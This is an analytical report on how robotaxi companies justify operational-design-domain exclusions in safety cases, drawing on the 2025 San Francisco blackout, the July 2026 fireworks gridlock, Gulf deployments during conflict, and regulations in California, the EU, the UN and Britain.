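In California, emergency services can send a company an "emergency geofencing message" that identifies an area its self-driving vehicles must avoid. *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, gives the company two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The requirement has applied since 1 July 2026 to companies that deploy Level 4 or 5 vehicles with a weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes).

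In a January 2026 draft of the accompanying definitions, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the message specifies a location, such as an address, junction or coordinates, and the initial duration of the restriction. Dispatchers, police officers, firefighters and ambulance crews can issue one. The definition does not require a physical barrier, so an officer could close a junction to robotaxis before any cones are in place. The format suits a fixed scene much better than a moving traffic break.

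The rule also covers vehicles already at a scene. Remote staff who know the vehicle's situation must answer a dedicated phone line within 30 seconds, and an official near the vehicle must be able to reach them just as quickly through a voice link. The staff must be able to immobilise the vehicle, let the official move it, or make it move as the official directs.

The two-minute limit applies only to sending the instruction. California DMV's press release, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), goes further than the regulation, stating that any vehicle inside the zone must exit and that no others may enter. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, an earlier draft prohibited vehicles from operating in the area until the agency reopened it, but the department agreed with commenters that this went beyond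 state law and changed the wording to a duty to issue direction. The statute, which FindLaw reproduces, also requires only that the company issue direction within two minutes.

A company can therefore meet the deadline while one of its taxis is still parked beside a fire engine. According to the press release, the department can still restrict or suspend a permit if vehicles violate a zone. In a safety case, compliance with the two-minute rule is evidence that the company sends instructions promptly, but not that the street is clear.

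In a hypothetical case, firefighters reach a burning building at 21:00, a dispatcher alerts the taxi company at 21:04, and at 21:06 the company tells its fleet to avoid the street. If one of its taxis uses the street every two minutes, three have driven into the scene by then. The instruction keeps later taxis out, but the company still needs evidence that its taxis can recognise hoses and fire engines by themselves.

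Obeying an instruction to leave an area can also cause harm. If a fire hose lies across a taxi's only way out, the taxi should not drive over it, even if a message requires it to leave. The company has to decide in advance when a taxi should stay where it is, alert remote staff and wait for an official to direct it.

The system may also have become usable later than the start date suggests. Once an official gives notice that they want to send these messages, the company has 30 business days to supply the necessary information. A city that gave notice on 1 July might have had to wait until mid-August.

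### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Traffic signals went dark across the city, and Waymo vehicles stopped at junctions and in traffic lanes.

Waymo had not excluded dark traffic signals from its operational design domain. Its vehicles are designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But vehicles sometimes sent requests for a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed. The power cut produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog built up, and vehicles waited in the road for an answer.

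Waymo's fleet coped with the power outage at first. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told a city hearing that the trouble came as the outage continued into the evening, The Voice of San Francisco reported. A sudden change like this is typical when the staff handling a queue are close to their limit.

If each check takes 30 seconds, the invented taxi company's ten remote operators can handle 20 a minute. Each taxi requests a check at one dark signal in five. Early in the outage, the fleet crosses 60 dark signals a minute and makes 12 requests, which the operators can answer. By evening the power cut has spread, and the fleet would cross 150 dark signals a minute and make 30 requests if all 200 taxis kept moving. The queue then grows until so many taxis are waiting that the rest make only 20 requests a minute. At that point about 67 taxis, a third of the fleet, are stopped at junctions,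 and each waits more than three minutes.

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority wrote that over 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled during the December power outage. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that city officials, citing Waymo's data, counted nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. One taxi can stop several times in an evening, so the number of vehicles may have been much lower. According to both accounts, people had to move more than 60 vehicles by hand.

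The effects on emergency services are clearer. SFCTA reports that at least three Waymo vehicles directly hindered crews, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. Deputy fire chief Pat Rabbitt told the hearing that a Waymo had encroached on a scene inside an area it was supposed to avoid, and that a firefighter had to deal with it in person.

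City dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and once waited 53 minutes on hold, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*. California's 30-second limit for answering such calls was not yet in force. Before certifying that it can meet the limit, a company should test its hotline during a mass stoppage, when a city is most likely to need it.

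Waymo eventually suspended the service, told its vehicles to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. The company linked the decision to the length of the outage and the city's advice that residents stay off the streets. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quotes Mayor Daniel Lurie as saying that he phoned the company's chief executive after hearing that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles, and asked for the cars to come off the road immediately. Both accounts may be true, but a safety case cannot rely on a mayor's intervention as its procedure for withdrawing vehicles.

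Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the vehicles did not seem to have suffered a software failure, and called the event an "operational management failure". This fits the evidence, although the software created the demand that staff could not meet, because engineers had designed the vehicles to request confirmation. Waymo wrote that it had introduced these checks during its early deployment and was now adapting them to its current scale. Its safety argument had relied on an assumption that no longer held for the larger fleet.

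The stopped vehicles also blocked one another. Stanford CIS points out that staff may have to free particular robotaxis before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each vehicle as independent. An operational design domain has the same limitation, because it describes the conditions around one vehicle. A Waymo could easily handle a single dark signal, but hundreds of vehicles met dark signals at the same time, with one pool of staff to help them. This was a condition of the whole fleet, and a list of roads, weather and speeds has no obvious place for it.

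Waymo's main change was to give the vehicles information about regional power cuts. Jain told the hearing that the company can now instruct the fleet, so vehicles no longer need to contact remote staff at dark signals. Waymo also gave its hotline staff more training and introduced a system for deciding which problems to deal with first.

Removing the checks addresses the cause of the backlog but also removes a safeguard, so Waymo needs evidence that its vehicles choose correctly without confirmation. The 7,000 crossings provide only limited evidence, because remote workers had confirmed some of them. Even if every crossing had been unaided and free of harm, the rule of three would support only a claim that fewer than one crossing in about 2,300 causes harm. The crossings also took place on one day in one city, with the same software and much of the same traffic, so they provide weaker evidence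 than 7,000 independent trials would.

Outsiders cannot check much else. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported in January that Waymo was still withholding basic figures. At the hearing on 2 March, the company's representatives declined to say how long disabled vehicles had obstructed traffic, how many vehicles there were for each remote operator, or when the company would increase its capacity to respond.

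### The fireworks congestion of July 2026

Waymo vehicles blocked San Francisco streets again on 4 July 2026, after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. Crowds, road closures and the closure of the bridge nearly stopped traffic around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge.

There seems to be no official count of the stranded vehicles. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports dozens, and one witness told the station he saw about 20. SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* reports around a dozen, while Waymo said "several". These figures may count different things, since a witness on one street cannot easily tell a disabled Waymo from one waiting behind it.

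At the junction of Lake and Arguello streets, a line of Waymos stopped behind a disabled one and did not drive round it, according to SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026). Human drivers farther back took some time to realise that the line was not moving, then began to overtake the cars one by one. Each waiting Waymo may have been behaving reasonably for a vehicle in a traffic jam, but together they turned one breakdown into a queue that stretched into the Presidio.

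Waymo blamed "extreme traffic congestion". Many people in the area also lost phone service, and Koopman told ABC7 San Francisco that a vehicle without communications cannot get help. He added that a few dozen remote assistants could not free 100 cars at once. Both could plausibly explain why vehicles stayed put, but nobody has shown publicly that lost connections stopped these vehicles.

Some taxis stood for so long that their batteries ran flat and tow trucks had to remove them. This is another way a safe stop can deteriorate. If an electric taxi draws 3 kilowatts for its computers, sensors and air conditioning while standing still, it uses 12 kilowatt-hours in a four-hour jam. Before a large event, the company could keep taxis out of the area unless they have at least that much charge to spare.

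At least two Waymos also drove over lit fireworks that night. One was carrying passengers and did not catch fire, while the other was empty and burned. Nobody was hurt in either incident.

Oscar Slotosch of Validas, a consultancy that sells safety case services, argued afterwards that a domain description abstract enough to reuse in many cities will miss unusual events like this one. His general point is sound, but he offers no evidence about how Waymo's domain affected its vehicles that evening. The display should also have been among the easier events to exclude, because its date and place were public. The taxi company could close the surrounding district to pickups from late afternoon and bring its vehicles out before the crowd leaves. An emergency message sent after the roads have jammed is much less effective, because taxis stuck in traffic cannot leave.

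Waymo said it was evaluating ways to make its service more resilient in major traffic disruptions, but it did not name any specific change in its statements to reporters.

### Robotaxis in the Gulf in March 2026

War combines many of these problems and adds new ones. Chinese robotaxi companies had expanded into the Gulf states because demand was strong and regulators were welcoming. In early March 2026, Iran's conflict with the United States and Israel disrupted the cities where these companies operated.

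Reuters reported on 3 March that WeRide had suspended its robotaxis in Dubai but was continuing its regular public service in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh. Pony.ai, which was still testing in the region, had paused its road tests in Dubai and Doha. It resumed them in Doha on 2 March and said it would return to Dubai's roads "at an appropriate time". Baidu's Apollo Go said it was in close contact with regulators and would adjust its services as needed.

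Ten days later, on 13 March, Autogo, part of the Abu Dhabi technology company K2, began commercial operations on Yas Island while satellite navigation was failing across the region. The National, a newspaper in the United Arab Emirates, reported that receivers were showing false locations in countries from Lebanon to Oman.

Satellite positioning signals can be jammed or spoofed. Jamming drowns out the signal, so the receiver gives no position, and a monitor can treat this as a lost sensor. Spoofing supplies a false signal that makes the receiver give a wrong but plausible position. According to K2, Autogo's vehicles compare the satellite position with what their cameras and laser scanners detect, discard the satellite signal if it is anomalous and navigate with the remaining sensors.

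Software can locate a vehicle without satellites by matching laser scans of kerbs, walls and signs to a stored map. If the match puts a taxi on one street and the satellite signal puts it 300 metres away, the software can easily reject the signal. A slow drift is harder to notice because the position never jumps suddenly. A false position that drifts by 10 centimetres a second is 3 metres off after half a minute, which is about the width of a lane.

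Most of what the public knows about these services comes from the companies themselves:

| Company | Its claim | Independent evidence in the coverage |
|---|---|---|
| WeRide | Suspended service in Dubai, regular service in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh | None: Reuters relays the company's statement |
| Pony.ai | Paused tests in Doha and Dubai, then resumed them in Doha | None: Reuters relays the company's statement |
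| Autogo | Its vehicles reject false satellite signals and keep an accurate position | One reporter's ride, during which the safety officer on board did not touch the steering wheel |

The newspaper's reporting supports the claim that interference was widespread, but it does not establish whether any occurred during the reporter's ride. Even if it did, one uneventful trip would reveal little about a rare failure. A better test would compare the position a vehicle calculates under known interference with its true position, measured separately. Autogo's launch is also weak evidence that a taxi with nobody at the wheel could operate safely in the same conditions, because a safety officer on board can take over.

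WeRide said that all of its employees in the region were working from home and limiting unnecessary outings for their own safety, while it carried passengers as usual in two cities. There may be a good explanation, such as different levels of danger or the use of contractors to look after the vehicles. A safety case would have to include that explanation, because somebody has to reach a taxi that breaks down, and because the company needs a reason to judge a street safe enough for its customers but not for its staff.

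### What "armed conflict excluded" would have to mean

A company could respond to events like these by adding "armed conflict excluded" to its operational design domain. As worded, the exclusion has the same defect as "no severe weather", and no sensor on a taxi can measure armed conflict.

An exclusion for armed conflict requires somebody to declare that the condition holds. Governments may never formally declare war, and lawyers can argue for years over whether a conflict existed on a given day. A public warning from a civil defence authority is a better trigger because it specifies a time and an area. The company's own security staff might act sooner, but their employer loses money whenever its taxis are parked. A sensible rule would let them suspend the service before any official warning, but would not let them resume it while a warning is in force.

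The area to exclude during a conflict is hard to define. WeRide evidently decided city by city, though Reuters does not give the company's criteria. Excluding every country affected by the conflict would have required it to stop in Abu Dhabi and Riyadh as well as Dubai, but an exclusion limited to streets under direct attack would have been useless for planning. The company may also need different areas for different dangers, since satellite interference can reach cities that are not under attack.

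The hypothetical company may not have time to withdraw all its taxis. It needs 50 minutes to recall all 200, so if a warning gives five minutes' notice, only 20 can reach the depot. The other 180 need stopping places across the city, away from junctions, hospital entrances and evacuation routes. The company has to choose these places beforehand and store them in the vehicles, because an attack may also disable the mobile network.

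Excluding armed conflict means the company should not accept new trips, but it doesn't settle what to do with a passenger who is already on a trip when the warning comes. The passenger could be left on an exposed street if the taxi ends the trip at once, or taken towards the danger if it carries on. One possible default is to complete the trip if the destination is less than three minutes away and outside the warning area, and otherwise to drive to the nearest mapped shelter and unlock the doors. The passenger should be able to get out sooner. Whatever default the company chooses, the taxi must be able to carry it out without a connection.

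With those decisions made, the line might read as follows. All the values are illustrative.

| Part of the exclusion | Illustrative rule | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares it | The civil defence authority, or the company's security staff if they act first | The first attack may come before any warning |
| Where it applies | The whole city named in the warning | Interference and road closures may extend beyond it |
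| How fast taxis withdraw | No new trips within 1 minute, every taxi in a depot or a chosen stopping place within 5 | Jammed roads, occupied stopping places |
| What happens to passengers | A short trip ends at its destination, a longer one at a shelter | The shelter may be full, or the street to it closed |
| When service resumes | 12 hours after the warning ends and staff have checked the main roads | Damage on side streets, outdated maps |

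Pony.ai's statement that it would resume testing in Dubai "at an appropriate time" shows why the last row is necessary. A company under commercial pressure can make almost any time seem appropriate. If it states, before a conflict starts, the conditions for resuming, a hasty return is easier to challenge.

### Where these exclusions hold and where they fail

The three groups used to classify snow also work for the Los Angeles arrest and for a conflict like the one that led WeRide to stop operating in Dubai.

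| Case | Hazard | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Police cordon | A taxi carries its passenger into the line of fire | Excluded from service, kept in the safety case |
| Police cordon | A taxi stops beside the suspect and stays there | Never excludable |
| Armed conflict | The company sends a taxi to collect someone in a district under attack | Excluded from service, kept in the safety case |
| Armed conflict | A stopped taxi blocks an ambulance or strands its passenger in the open | Never excludable |

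In Los Angeles, a taxi that recognised the arrest and waited before the junction would have kept its passenger out of danger, so the first hazard belongs in the middle group. The exclusion works for every taxi that has not reached the scene once an officer has sent a message and the company has passed it on. It fails in the first few minutes, when the police are busy with the suspect and nobody has told the company. During that time, the safety case depends entirely on what the taxi can recognise, so a company without evidence of that ability has not justified the exclusion.

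The second hazard comes from stopping. A taxi already beside the truck has to keep moving, or move when an officer orders it to. The company has to test this as it would test any manoeuvre in normal service, because classifying the police scene as "outside the domain" does not protect the passenger.

The conflict exclusion is most effective before a trip begins. A company that refuses bookings throughout Dubai early enough can prevent nearly all new trips into danger there. The exclusion is much less effective for taxis already on the road when the first warning comes, and it does not cover hazards that spread beyond the suspended city. Satellite interference in Abu Dhabi, for example, was part of the ordinary operating conditions for any service there, so WeRide and Autogo could not exclude it on the grounds that the fighting was elsewhere.

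The remaining group is for hazards that are impossible in the deployment area. A history of peace is weaker evidence that armed conflict belongs in this group than the absence of railway tracks is for railway hazards. The Gulf was among the industry's most promising markets until the conflict reached it, and companies then had to make decisions about their fleets within days. A developer in a peaceful city can reasonably spend little effort on missiles, but it still needs a plan for stopping the whole fleet at short notice, with passengers on board and the phone network down, because a large power cut could require the same response.

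## Reviewing exclusions and keeping them true after launch

An assessor who reviews the taxi company's safety case has to decide whether the company has justified each exclusion. Some exclusions will come with a full argument and others with a single sentence, and a few will not look like exclusions at all. No standard prescribes an order of work, but the duties that UL 4600 and the York guidance place on authors suggest this one:

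1. List every exclusion, wherever it appears.
2. Find the argument attached to each one.
3. Check that its limit is measurable, with a threshold, a data source and a detection time.
4. Trace the evidence that the taxis usually avoid the condition, detect it and stop safely.
5. Add up the residual risk over all the exclusions.
6. Look for foreseeable conditions that appear nowhere in the safety case.

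The written ODD is only a starting point for the list of exclusions, because a company may also exclude conditions through its map, dispatch rules, instructions to remote staff or passenger terms. Nobody could list everything that a restrictive ODD bars, so the assessor should concentrate on conditions that could arise in the deployment area.

Reading the argument before the evidence helps an assessor notice gaps. Loba and colleagues cite a warning from Hobbs and colleagues that developers who gather evidence first tend to build the argument around it. For example, if the taxi company has thousands of test records from fog, it may use them to justify excluding smoke, although nobody has tested what ash does to the lenses. An assessor who starts with the records may be impressed by their number and miss this gap.

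The assessor can trace one figure, such as the share of ODD exits that the taxis detect, back to the test records. The records should show which software the taxis were running and whether the test conditions resembled real exits. For instance, a detection rate measured in snow that the company can forecast is poor evidence of how well the taxis detect sudden squalls.

HORIBA MIRA's *Automated Vehicle Safety Assurance* (2022), a report for Britain's Department for Transport, suggests finding missing conditions by separating the ODD from a "target operating domain", which describes the actual place where the vehicle will work. The report says the target domain should identify exact routes or areas, because some hazards are specific to one place. Under its proposal, a company could not test in Greenwich and Coventry and then deploy on an untested route in Milton Keynes.

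An assessor can also start from records of what has already happened in an area, such as fire service call-outs, flood maps, road closures and event calendars. The safety case has a gap if it neither includes nor excludes a condition in those records.

### A wildfire-smoke entry, before and after

Suppose the taxi company operates in a city near dry hills, and wildfire smoke drifts over it in some summers. This table compares a weak entry for smoke with a repaired one. All values are illustrative.

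| Part of the entry | Weak version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | "Heavy smoke is outside the ODD." | Taxis drive only while the optical range is at least 200 metres and they can detect a mapped landmark 30 metres away. Cameras check both and report a breach within 5 seconds. |
| Avoidance | "Dispatchers check the air-quality forecast every morning." | Dispatchers stop bookings in a district if the fire service issues an evacuation warning or any taxi there measures less than 400 metres. In a replay of five past fire seasons, this prevented 60% of encounters. |
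| Detection | "The vehicle detects smoke." | In track tests with artificial smoke, the monitor caught 190 of 200 breaches. The estimate assumes 90%. |
| Stopping | "The vehicle reaches a minimal risk condition." | The taxi slows to 25 km/h and drives to a mapped bay away from evacuation routes. If the bay is full, it tries the next one and alerts remote staff. |
| Remaining risk | "Negligible." | 40 exits a year, 4 of them undetected, and 0.12 expected injuries. |
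| What reopens the argument | Nothing stated | Eight undetected exits within a year, or one stop on an evacuation route. |

Air-quality forecasts are a weak basis for keeping taxis out of smoke. They are meant to show whether the air is harmful to breathe, and they usually cover a wide area over several hours. The exclusion needs to depend on how far a taxi's cameras can see on one street at one moment. The company's visibility limit already covers this, so the repaired entry reuses that limit and adds evidence about smoke.

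The risk estimate uses the same formula as the one for snow. Without precautions, 100 trips a year would encounter thick smoke and so leave the operational design domain. Avoidance reduces that to 40. The taxis detect 36 of these exits and stop, and one in 1,000 of those stops injures someone, which adds 0.036 expected injuries a year. They miss the other four, and one in 50 undetected exits injures someone, which adds 0.08.

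An assessor should still raise weaknesses in the repaired entry. Artificial smoke contains no ash and does not turn the daylight orange. Future fire seasons may be more severe than past ones. The average number of injuries per stop is a poor measure of the harm a taxi could cause by blocking the only road out of a burning district, because a single stop could endanger hundreds of people. Under the entry, one stop on an evacuation route is therefore enough to reopen the argument.

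The assessor then adds the smoke estimate to the others. Suppose the company has set a limit of 0.2 expected injuries a year for all its exclusions together:

| Exclusion | Expected injuries a year (illustrative) |
|---|---|
| Snow | 0.01 |
| Flooded streets | 0.05 |
| Wildfire smoke | 0.12 |
| Fire scenes and police cordons | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.22 |

Each exclusion is within the limit by itself, but together they exceed it. The true total may be higher, because a wildfire can bring smoke, road closures, power cuts and an overloaded phone network on the same afternoon. If separate teams wrote the four entries, each team may have assumed that everything else was working normally.

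### Faults that show on the page

Assessors can spot several common faults from the wording of an entry, before they look at any test data.

| Fault | How it shows on the page | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| An exclusion with no argument | The condition appears in a list of limits and nowhere else | The reason why excluding it leaves an acceptable risk |
| A limit that no sensor measures | A word such as "heavy", or a number without a data source | The sensor, its error and the time it needs |
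| A forecast treated as certain | The text goes straight from "we check the forecast" to "taxis will not meet smoke" | How often forecasts are wrong, and what happens to taxis already on the road |
| A stop assumed harmless | The argument ends at "minimal risk condition" | Where taxis stop, who is behind them and whom they block |
| A domain redrawn after an incident | The limit is newer than the incident, which is missing from the safety case | The version of the ODD in force on the day |

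The weak smoke entry offers an argument, but no sensor measures its limit, and the argument depends on the forecast being right and on stopping being harmless. A redrawn domain is harder to spot because the current text can look sound. Suppose a taxi drives into thick smoke in August, and the company adds smoke to its exclusions in September. If the company then describes the August event as "operation outside the ODD" in the October edition of the safety case, it removes a failure from the record by applying a limit that did not exist at the time.

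Tightening an ODD after an incident is often the right response, and Loba and colleagues list it among the changes a developer might make when a vehicle doesn't detect snowfall well enough. But it is a mistake to apply the new limit to the earlier incident. The company should judge the incident against the ODD in force at the time, keep it in the statistics, and then justify the new exclusion like any other. Waymo avoided this mistake in its flood recall by adding weather limits while still reporting a defect in its software.

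### What regulators require

California has the most detailed rules on ODD limits. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced their adoption on 28 April 2026. The DMV's *Order to Adopt* for deployment requires manufacturers to identify the ODD and certify that their vehicles are "designed to be incapable of operating in the autonomous mode outside" it. Manufacturers must also list restricted conditions such as bad weather, explain how the vehicle identifies weather that requires it to stop, and describe how the ADS reacts outside its ODD.

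The certificate makes more sense as a statement about design than as a literal claim. On that reading, the vehicle should not start a trip outside its ODD, and should end the trip if it leaves the ODD on the way. Taken literally, the certificate would be false for almost any road vehicle, because snow can begin in the middle of a trip. The department also requires a description of how the vehicle reacts outside its ODD, which shows that it expects exits. California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) even gives an example in which officials send an automated truck onto an emergency route that its ODD does not cover.

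Manufacturers must submit a "comprehensive description" of a safety case, with evidence on functional safety, hazards that arise without a fault, artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and operations. For cars, they must also complete 50,000 test miles on public roads throughout the intended operational design domain (ODD). California DMV's *Order to Adopt* for testing also requires manufacturers to test under controlled conditions that simulate each ODD before they test on public roads. Neither rule requires testing outside the ODD. If smoke is excluded from the ODD, a company could meet the mileage requirement without ever testing a stop in smoke, so an assessor has to ask separately for evidence that such stops are safe.

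A manufacturer needs approval before it widens its ODD by removing a restricted condition from its permit, but narrowing the ODD by adding one is not on the list of changes that need an amended application. This is sensible when a storm is coming, because a company should be able to withdraw at once, but it also makes it easier to redraw a domain after an incident. The department has some protection against this because it can suspend a permit if a company fails to report changed application information within 10 business days.

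California's regulator can also narrow an ODD, for example by restricting the weather in which a fleet may operate, and can demand information about any ODD exit. It may immediately suspend vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall. That power appears to cover Waymo's flood recall, but Waymo was still carrying passengers in San Francisco in November. Robotaxi companies must also meet separate requirements from the state's Public Utilities Commission, which the new rules leave unchanged, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026).

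In the European Union, the main text is *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It sets the procedures and technical specifications for type approval, in which an authority approves a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. Loba and colleagues cite it as requiring a safety argument. Wagner and Carlan write that it sets explicit performance requirements and guides developers in deriving test scenarios relevant to the ODD.

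The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the regulation on 24 March 2026, producing the version now in force. According to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026), the amendment removed the cap on the number of vehicles with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself. The draft recitals, which Europalov reproduces, call for extra safety requirements suited to parking areas and very low speeds, and adapt several definitions to the United Nations framework. The EU has thus allowed mass production for a use with a very narrow ODD, where there are fewer outside conditions to argue about.

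On 24 June 2026, the United Nations adopted Regulation No. 185 and its companion, Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Regulation No. 185 sets uniform provisions for approving vehicles with an ADS, and covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and some light vehicles. It is still in its six-month objection period, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. Bennett Jones' *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) predicts that Canada will update its own standards in the coming years.

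According to GlobalAutoRegs, a Japanese official who helped lead the drafting said both texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and in-service monitoring than on pass/fail tests. Assessors will therefore have to judge whether a smoke limit of 200 metres is good enough. A May 2026 guidance document offers them help with defining an ODD, structuring a safety case and deciding which critical events manufacturers must report.

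Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a national system for authorising self-driving vehicles and leaves much of the technical detail to later regulations. The government has aimed to have the full system in place in the second half of 2027. HORIBA MIRA's report predates the Act, and its proposals are not law. It recommended separate reports from the manufacturer on the vehicle and from the operator on the specific deployment. This division suits exclusions because the manufacturer knows whether the taxi can stop in smoke, while the operator knows which roads people would use to escape a fire.

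### Who answers for harm outside the domain

These rules mostly govern what companies must submit, rather than who pays when a vehicle outside its ODD injures someone. California requires manufacturers to prove, through insurance, a bond or their own funds, that they can pay court judgments for deaths, injuries and damage in collisions their vehicles cause. The rule has no exception for collisions outside the ODD, so a pedestrian injured in one can expect the manufacturer to be able to pay, but still has to win the case.

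Since 1 July 2026, California police have also been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer when a vehicle in autonomous mode appears to break a traffic law. That rule makes no exception for vehicles outside their ODD either, but the manufacturer's certificate that the ADS obeys traffic law covers only driving within the ODD.

In Britain, once the 2024 Act is fully in force, prosecutors will generally be unable to charge a person in the driving seat for how the vehicle drives while an authorised self-driving feature is engaged. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, the insurer of an automated vehicle compensates the victim and can then claim the money back from whoever was responsible. Both rules depend mainly on whether the vehicle was driving itself. A dispute about the ODD therefore mostly concerns the insurer, the manufacturer and the operator, and the injured person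 need not wait for them to settle it.

Loba and colleagues expect courts to examine the safety argument after an incident. If the company excluded smoke without giving a reason, that exclusion could count against it.

### Counting exits and near-exits

Even a well-justified exclusion can become wrong after launch when the fleet grows, the weather changes or engineers update the software. UL 4600 deals with this through safety performance indicators, measurements that show when a claim in the safety case may be false. Wagner and Carlan divide them into lagging indicators, such as crashes and near hits, and leading indicators, such as sensor failures, which may give warning before anyone is hurt.

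For each exclusion, the taxi company can count:

- exits that the taxis detected, and where they stopped;
- exits that they missed, which staff find later from video and outside records;
- near-exits, in which a reading came close to its limit without crossing it.

Near-exits are useful because they happen more often than exits. If the smoke limit is an optical range of 200 metres, the company might count every trip on which the range falls below 300 metres. A rise in that number suggests that exits will follow, even if none has happened yet. HORIBA MIRA similarly argues that engineers should record a near miss in testing when a vehicle fails to detect a pedestrian who happens not to step into its path, so that they can find the flaw without waiting for a collision.

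The company should regularly check the detection rate against outside evidence. Suppose air-quality records and stored video show 40 exits in a summer, of which the monitor flagged 36. That matches the 90% in the smoke entry, but with so few cases the true rate could be as low as about 79%. The company should keep checking before relying on the figure for a larger fleet.

The threshold for reopening the argument has to allow for chance. The smoke entry gives a predicted rate of four undetected exits a year. If exits occur independently at that rate, the count will reach eight in about one year out of 20, so a threshold of eight causes few false alarms. If the true rate has risen to 12 a year, the count will reach eight in about nine years out of ten. However, one smoky afternoon can cause several misses, so the company should also count the days with misses.

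For some events, the threshold for reopening the safety argument should be one occurrence. A Waymo vehicle became stranded in San Antonio floodwater about two weeks before another ended up in a creek. If Waymo had set that threshold for entering deep water, it would have had to reopen its flood argument after the first event.

Loba and colleagues want developers to look for the root cause when an indicator crosses its threshold, and then choose a response. If the original assumption or threshold was wrong, developers may recalibrate it. They may need to change the vehicle, the ODD or the structure of the argument.

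Recalibration needs the closest scrutiny, because raising a threshold is much easier than fixing a sensor. If a company counts 12 missed exits against a limit of eight and then raises the limit to 15, it removes the warning without making anyone safer. The assessor should ask for the new risk estimate as well as the new threshold. Wagner and Carlan accept that some violations may require a company to ground its fleet while it finds the cause, and they describe choosing between safety and keeping the service running as a challenge. That choice is easier to make before launch, when no passengers depend on the service.

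California's routine statistics do not provide these counts. Companies with driverless vehicles must report "immobilizations" every quarter, but the definition covers only stops in an active traffic lane after which someone has to retrieve the vehicle or drive it, in person or remotely. It excludes a taxi that misses an exit and drives on, or one that waits in the road until a remote assistant gives it advice. Most of the stoppages during the San Francisco power cut would probably have gone unreported under this definition, because few of them ended with someone moving the vehicle by hand.

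### When the domain grows

A company that wants to serve a new district has to find out which parts of its safety case the change affects. Repeating the whole analysis is expensive, and checking only the new roads may miss something. *ODD Change Management*, from the German software engineering institute Fraunhofer IESE, describes a method for three kinds of change: expanding a service that started small, moving a system to another region (such as from Japan to Europe), and moving a system to a different field (such as from a warehouse to public roads).

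Engineers build a model of the operating environment and link each element to the safety work that depends on it, such as a hazard analysis or an event in a fault tree. They then compare the old and new environments using shared abstract concepts, such as "Humans at Risk", which could cover both warehouse workers and pedestrians. An algorithm follows the links and lists the safety requirements engineers need to recheck.

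The taxi company's expansion into a hilly district shows why the links matter. A downhill slope of 10% reduces the taxi's braking by about 1 metre per second squared. At 40 km/h on a wet street, this increases its stopping distance from 16 metres to about 18, still well within the 30 metres at which it detects a pedestrian. On snow, the slope reduces braking from 2 to about 1 metre per second squared, and the stopping distance at the same speed grows from 36 metres to 67. To stop within 30 metres on snow, the taxi would have to slow to 26 km/h on the slope, compared with 36 km/h on level ground.

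Snow is still outside the ODD after the expansion, but the argument for excluding it no longer holds at the old speed. An engineer who reviewed only the conditions inside the new ODD would see the small change on wet streets and approve adding the hills. If road gradient were linked to every stopping calculation, including those for excluded conditions, the algorithm would flag the snow argument too.

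The method can follow only recorded links. If nobody linked gradient to snow, the algorithm will report no problem. Fraunhofer IESE has built a prototype and says it refined the approach in industry projects, but it gives no figures for how many affected requirements the algorithm finds or misses. The institute also sells related services. The algorithm's output is best treated as a starting list for engineers to check against the new streets.

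To extend a permit to a new area in California, a car manufacturer must submit an updated safety case description and drive at least 25,000 test miles throughout the intended ODD. As with the original permit, those miles don't have to include any excluded conditions.

### What outsiders can check

Wagner and Carlan report that Uber's self-driving division was the first developer to publish an outline of its safety argument, that the truck developer Aurora released the top four levels of its argument in 2023, and that Waymo has described its general approach. Their own company, Edge Case Research, published nine levels of a template but not the templates for the supporting work.

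These publications show how a developer divides up the claim that its vehicles are safe. But most of the evidence that matters for an exclusion is at a lower level, in the detection rates, stopping tests and number of exits from the ODD. A reader who sees only the claim "the vehicle responds safely at the limits of its ODD" cannot tell whether it is based on three trials or 3,000.

Regulators may not see everything either. California asks for a description of the safety case, and its outline of the system design covers only "non-proprietary aspects". HORIBA MIRA proposed that British regulators receive a report instead of the full safety case, which it thought might be impractical to scrutinise. A summary is reasonable for a first reading, but assessors cannot trace evidence through it, so they need the right to request the records behind any figure. California's regulator can request more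 information and consult outside experts, so it could carry out such a review.

The public gets less information. For Level 3 cars, California requires a public website that describes the ODD. For driverless fleets, the manufacturer must send the ODD, the list of roads and the hours of operation to local authorities, but the deployment rules do not require it to publish its safety case. Manufacturers can therefore keep some figures private, such as how often Waymo's vehicles encounter deep water.
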